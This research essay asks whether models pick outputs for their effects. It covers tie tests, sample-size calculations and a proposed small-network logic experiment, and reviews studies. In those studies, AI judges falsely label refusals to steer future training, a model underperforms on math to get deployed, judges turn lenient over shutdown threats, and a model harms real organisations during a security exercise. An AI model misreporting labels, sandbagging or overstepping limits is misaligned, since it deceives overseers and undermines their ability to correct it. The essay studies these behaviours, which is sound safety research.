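The fixed-answer design detects a model's concern for effects only if it is strong enough to make the model answer wrongly. A weaker concern might show up when several answers are equally correct. Suppose a theorem has one proof by induction and another by contradiction, and a checker accepts both. The model learns that mathematicians will put a proof by induction in a textbook and file a proof by contradiction in a drawer. Researchers then swap the two destinations and see whether the model changes how often it gives each proof.

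How much room training leaves for such a concern depends on the training standard. Suppose a file of recorded proofs contains each kind half the time. A network that favoured one kind 55% of the time would lose about 0.005 nats per tied theorem, since

$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.50}{0.55}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.50}{0.45}\approx 0.005$$

That pressure against the preference is small, but it applies on every tie. A checker that accepts any valid proof applies no such pressure, so a prover trained with one is the more likely of the two to show a preference in a tie test.

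Some recent experiments on language models resemble this design. In *Social Priors* (2026), a model receives two tasks, picks one and has to complete it. The tasks come in versions that differ only in who benefits, which may be a user who needs the result, a third party, the model itself or nobody. The paper runs every pair in both orders, in case the model favours whichever option comes first. It also measures the choice from the probabilities the model gives to "A" and "B", which is more precise than sampling single answers.

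*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports how models choose between gambles and safe options, with stakes of ten tokens, when the winnings go to the model itself, a person or another AI. Five of nine models treated at least some of these beneficiaries differently. Kimi K3 switched to the safe option 1.82 tokens earlier for a person than for itself. These gambles have no correct answer, so a model can take the beneficiary into account without losing accuracy. A test with valid proofs would show whether models also do this when a task has several correct answers.

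### How many trials a test needs

A small shift is hard to tell from chance. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a shift that is really there, the number of trials needed in each condition is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates in the two conditions. Detecting a move from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 trials per condition. A move from 50% to 51% takes about 39,200, so an experiment with 1,560 trials that finds nothing has not ruled out a very weak preference.

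The fixed-answer design needs fewer trials when the questions are easy. If a model normally gets 2% of them wrong, about 270 trials per condition are enough to detect a rise to 7%, because rates near zero vary less by chance. This test is still harder to fail, since the model has to give a wrong answer to a question it could easily have got right.

Both numbers apply to independent trials. Ten answers about one theorem tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than one answer about each of ten theorems. Using the same theorems in both conditions helps because researchers can compare the answers about each theorem across conditions.

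Prompt wording is another source of noise. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds odd behaviour in language models and investigates it by editing the prompt and sampling 30 responses to each version. In one case, a model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Thirty responses are enough to detect an effect that large, but from a starting rate of 50% they can reliably detect only shifts of about 32 percentage points or more. The paper also reports that trivial edits changed some outputs for no apparent reason. For example, the name of a story's main character changed from "Sarah" to "Anna". A test of effects should therefore phrase each consequence in many ways, since otherwise it may measure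 a reaction to one phrase.

### Learners that change their own data

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports early tests of whether a learner would make its own future data easier to predict when its designers wanted only accurate predictions. The learner's outputs had real consequences, which nobody described to it.

In their supervised test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so predicting zero for each minimizes the expected squared error at that step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no randomness at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds just over 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but removes a larger error at the next step if the other number's variance is normally well above 0.25.

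A second test uses a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting raises the current round's reward by half a point and lowers the next round's reward by one point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the learner to maximize only its immediate reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect.

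Ordinary training passed both tests, but the results changed when the researchers added *population-based training*, in which many learners train in parallel and copies of the best regularly replace the worst. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed present performance for future performance, although the performance measure had not changed. Bengio and colleagues exclude this kind of selection when they require consequence-invariant training.

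Cooperation also persisted without selection between learners. When Krueger and colleagues trained a learner by Q-learning, the kind of value estimation that DQN uses, with no weight on future rewards, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner usually repeated its last move, so when it cooperated, it had probably also cooperated in the previous round, which raised its current reward. This made cooperation look more rewarding than it was. Training can evidently pick up on a correlation between an output and a good outcome even when the output did not cause it.

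The remedy was to rotate learners among several copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited whichever learner came next. This brought both tests close to the results of ordinary training, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and very frequent selection. Rotation did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training predicted clicks more accurately and also changed users' interests faster and further.

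These experiments support the claim that plain gradient descent on a prediction loss does not reward outside effects. They also show that behavioural tests can reveal only so much about a network's internals. The learner in the supervised test had two adjustable numbers and the one in the prisoner's dilemma had one, too few to model the effects of their outputs. Both still learned outputs that succeeded through their effects, because the selection process favoured those outputs, much as the thermostat's usefulness comes from its designers.

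### Reversing what a label will cause

Researchers have come closest to the fixed-answer design with language models that act as judges. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a report on Anthropic's research blog, used 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an operator's instruction. In ten of them, the operator wanted help with experiments meant to distress AI systems, and in the other eight, with a system for surveilling citizens. The judge had to label whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

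The versions of the prompt differed only in what they said the label would cause. In the standard version, developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" as negative examples, which would train later models not to refuse. In the reversed version, they would use transcripts labelled "compliant" as negative examples, so falsely labelling a refusal "compliant" would discourage refusals. A third version left out the sentence about how the labels would be used. Each judge answered 90 times per version. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the false label in 74.4% of its answers to the standard version, 18.9% without the sentence and 3.3% in the reversed version. For Claude Mythos Preview, the rates were 85.6%, 27.8% and 16.7%.

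Distraction can't easily explain the result. Compared with the version without consequences, false labels rose in one version and fell in the reversed one, whereas a judge distracted by any mention of training would have made more mistakes in both. The 71-point drop is also far larger than the 20 or so points that 90 independent answers can reliably detect, which leaves plenty of margin for the fact that the 90 answers cover only 18 transcripts. In some reasoning summaries, the judges acknowledged that the model had refused, then gave the training consequence as the reason for labelling it "compliant".

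The size of the effect depended heavily on how precisely the prompt defined the label. Under the default wording, a judge could interpret refusing a harmful request as complying with the developer's principles, though not with the operator. Lynch and colleagues then added a definition under which any refusal, delay or question counts as non-compliant, even for ethical reasons. With this definition, Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time in the standard version. Mythos Preview gave the false label only 6.7% of the time, but 75.6% of its answers contained no valid label, and the researchers found that most such answers across the Claude judges were deliberate refusals. So a good part of the original effect came from an ambiguity that made both labels roughly equally defensible.

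Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the false labels. When judges saw the default wording but could decline to label a transcript, Opus 4.8 still chose the false label 16.7% of the time in the standard version, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 26.7% of the time. When the consequence was reversed, no Claude judge chose it more than 3.3% of the time.

Models from other companies were much less affected. In the standard version with the default wording, the false-label rate was 11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so other models might react as strongly to different material.

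A change of label does not show whether the judge misread the transcript or answered against its own reading. Researchers could try to check this from the network's activations. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) reports that instructions such as a negated question lowered the accuracy of a model's stated verdict by 0.127, but lowered the accuracy of the internal judgment read from its activations by only 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the same method showed that a judge's internal judgment stayed at "non-compliant" while its label switched with the consequences, that would be good evidence that the consequences influenced the choice of label and not the understanding of the transcript.

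### Leniency without a reversal

An experiment without a proper reversal is much harder to interpret. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave three judge models the same 1,520 responses and asked whether each was safe. They added one of three sentences to the prompt, saying that the evaluated model would be retrained if it scored low, permanently shut down if it scored low, or released to millions of users if it scored high.

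The judges mostly became more lenient. The sentence about release caused the largest shift, lowering one judge's rate of flagging subtly harmful responses as unsafe from 33.1% to 23.3%. Gupta and colleagues had expected this sentence to make judges stricter, and concluded that the judges were avoiding conflict rather than reasoning about consequences. However, a lenient verdict helps the evaluated model in all three conditions, by preventing retraining, preventing shutdown or allowing release, so a judge that favoured that model would also have become more lenient. A condition in which a low score helped the evaluated model would have separated the two explanations.

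One of the three judges writes out its reasoning before it answers. A keyword search of that reasoning in 4,560 judgments found no mention of the stated consequences. So although reading a model's reasoning worked for some of Anthropic's judges, it can miss an influence that comparing answers reveals.

### Preferences that do not change the work

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a test closer to the prover's situation, because it used mathematics questions with fixed answers. Researchers told a model that its goal was to advance human progress through mathematical research. When they also told it that developers would not deploy it if it got more than half the answers right, it scored lower and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The prompt supplied both the goal and the consequence, so the model only had to work out how they were connected.

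The effect can disappear when researchers rely on the model's own preferences instead of giving it a goal. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven language models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. They used these choices to rank the outcomes for each model, and the rankings predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The researchers told each model that if its entry won, the sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

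Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is not reliably different from chance. The judges could detect differences in quality, since they preferred work done under plain instructions to make an effort 76.8% of the time. Work done after a promise to fund something generally harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done when the prompt named no cause. So a model can rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks higher.

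This seems to conflict with the experiment on labels, but the tasks differ. A judge can act on a preference by changing a single word, while a writer has to produce a better essay. A model that already writes about as well as it can, even without special encouragement, may have no easy way to do that. If so, a tie test should be the most sensitive, since switching between two valid proofs takes the model almost no effort.

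A model may also know an action's effect and still take the action when its task calls for it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security exercise in which a Claude model noted that its next step would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, decided that it was in a simulation, and went on to harm real organisations. In a later assessment, Anthropic found that stronger signs that the environment was real made the model much more likely to say that it might be real, but the model mostly continued until the evidence was unambiguous.

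### Why these results do not settle the dispute

Every language model in these experiments had broad pretraining and then further training as an assistant. The judges' question had a consequence-independent answer, but the judges' training went far beyond such questions. The results therefore show that effect-sensitive choice can occur on a consequence-independent question, but not whether training on such questions alone would produce it.

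The prompts also spelled out the consequences. A judge that reads that its label will be used to retrain future models does not need to predict that effect. Removing the sentence does not fully solve this, because the prompt used by Lynch and colleagues still described the judges as classifiers in a post-training pipeline. When the researchers deleted that description as well, the false-label rate improved clearly only for Opus 4.7, from 25.6% to 8.9%, while the changes for the other three Claude judges were smaller than the noise. A deployed prover will rarely read a description of what its proofs will cause, so it would have to predict those effects itself for its choices to depend on them.

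A model's answers may also depend on their effects because the model is imitating people. Human writing includes many stories of examiners who raise a mark to save a student and officials who falsify a form on principle, so a model continuing a text about a conscientious judge may predict that the judge will act similarly. If the dependence comes only from the character, a prompt about an indifferent clerk should produce different answers. A safety team would have reason to worry about this behaviour whatever its source, but it would not be evidence that training on proofs or fixed text makes a system pursue effects of its own accord.

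Models may also suspect that they are being tested. One of the Claude judges reasoned that the framing was designed to manipulate its training. Suspicion could weaken an effect, if the model concludes that nothing real depends on its answer, or strengthen it, if the model gives the answer it thinks the story calls for. In other work that Lynch and colleagues cite, suppressing a model's internal representations of being tested raised its rate of blackmail in a simulated scenario from 0% to about 7%. Excluding transcripts in which a model mentions a test does not solve this problem, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

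Small networks trained from random weights avoid most of these difficulties. They have no characters to imitate except those the researchers put in the data, no concept of a safety test, and no history of training on people's reactions. The researchers entirely control what the networks can learn about the effects of their outputs.

### An experiment with small networks

The task could be to write the next step of a derivation in simple logic, as in the training that *Logic Before Language* describes. Ties between possible next steps would arise naturally in many derivations. If the goal requires proving "A and B", the network can derive A first (left-first) or B first (right-first), and the proof is equally valid and equally long either way.

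Each derivation would begin with the name of a prover, K, M or J. Some networks would also train on short texts saying that K's next theorem is short when K goes left-first and long when K goes right-first, and that the reverse is true for M. The texts would never mention J. The researchers would actually draw every theorem at random, so nothing in training would reward either order. Theorem length is a good choice of effect because the critics suspect that a learned preference for solving theorems could generalize into a preference for easier ones.

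Four groups of networks would separate the explanations:

| Training data | What the network can learn about effects |
|---|---|
| Derivations only | Nothing |
| Derivations and texts on an unrelated subject | Nothing, though it has learned to read |
| Derivations and texts on what follows from K's and M's steps | Which order leads to which kind of theorem |
| The same, with stories of provers who choose steps to get short theorems | Also how someone who cared would act |

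The test measures how often a network chooses the order that the texts link to a short next theorem. A network that ignores effects would choose that order half the time. A general habit of going left would cancel out because the helpful order is opposite for K and M. Half the test theorems should be short and half long, so that the result isn't skewed if K goes left on short theorems merely because it associates the words "left" and "short".

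With 2,500 ties per network, the standard error of each network's rate is one percentage point. Testing more ties would not remove the need for many networks, because D'Amour and colleagues found that copies differing only in their random starting weights can behave differently outside their training data. If the rates of otherwise identical networks varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference between two groups would take about 16 networks in each.

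The researchers should run each group twice, once with a stored file that records both orders equally often and once with a checker that accepts either order. Only the file applies the slight pressure against a preference described above. In both runs, they must choose which networks to keep by fixed criteria, such as accuracy on a held-out file, and never by what happens after the networks answer. The experiments of Krueger and colleagues show how easily selecting networks by what happens afterward would spoil the result.

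Two checks would show whether a null result is meaningful. First, the networks that read the texts should correctly complete sentences such as "K went left-first, so its next theorem was". If they can't, they never learned about the effects. Second, the experiment should include a group of networks whose choice of order does determine the length of their next theorem, and whose training rewards the total score over several theorems. These networks should learn to choose the helpful order. If the tie test doesn't detect that habit in them, it is too weak to detect it in the others.

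Researchers would then train a linear probe on the networks' activations to predict whether a network's next step leads to a short theorem or a long one. Because the effect depends on both the name and the step, a probe that could detect only "left" would be right half the time. The networks that had read unrelated texts would provide another baseline. Even if the probe succeeded, researchers would need a causal edit to show that the network uses what the probe finds. Karvonen and colleagues gave AI agents three tools for reading activations, and none helped the agents predict which edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The tools often revealed the relevant concept and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one caused the other.

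These experiments would favour the commenter's claim that training on consequence-independent tasks yields a direct mapping if the networks that read about K and M took each order equally often, the group with real effects learned the helpful order, and probes found nothing beyond the baseline. The networks that read about K and M would then correctly predict what follows from K's steps when completing sentences about K, but would not compute it while writing a proof. Cohen and Hutter expect roughly this of a system that models the world but doesn't connect its own computation to it.

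If the probes found the effects while the choices stayed even, the networks would model the effects of their outputs, but their choices would not depend on those effects. Cohen and Hutter's claim about the missing connection would look weaker, although the provers' names make the connection easier to draw than it would be in real text. The result would encourage Bengio and colleagues, whose design depends on forecasting effects without acting on them.

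If networks that had read no stories about provers' preferences still shifted towards short theorems, that would favour the critics. Nothing in the training would have rewarded that preference, so the preference would have had to generalize from the task. The evidence would be strongest if the shift also appeared in networks trained on the stored file, which penalizes the shift. If only the networks that had read such stories shifted, imitation would be the better explanation, and the content of the training text would matter more than the kind of task.

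The argument that a network learns a direct mapping is weaker when the network has spare capacity. Repeating the experiment with networks of one million, ten million and a hundred million parameters would show whether the probe results or the choices change with size.

Clear results from small networks might not carry over to large provers, since a small network may be too weak to plan at all. Researchers could narrow this gap by running the same tie test on a language model before and after training it on proofs. They would base the effects on facts about mathematicians that the model already knows, such as that one journal's referees dislike proofs by contradiction, and would never mention the effects in the prompt. If the model had a preference before the proof training and a weaker one afterwards, that would suggest that broad pretraining produced the preference and that the proof training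 was weakening it.
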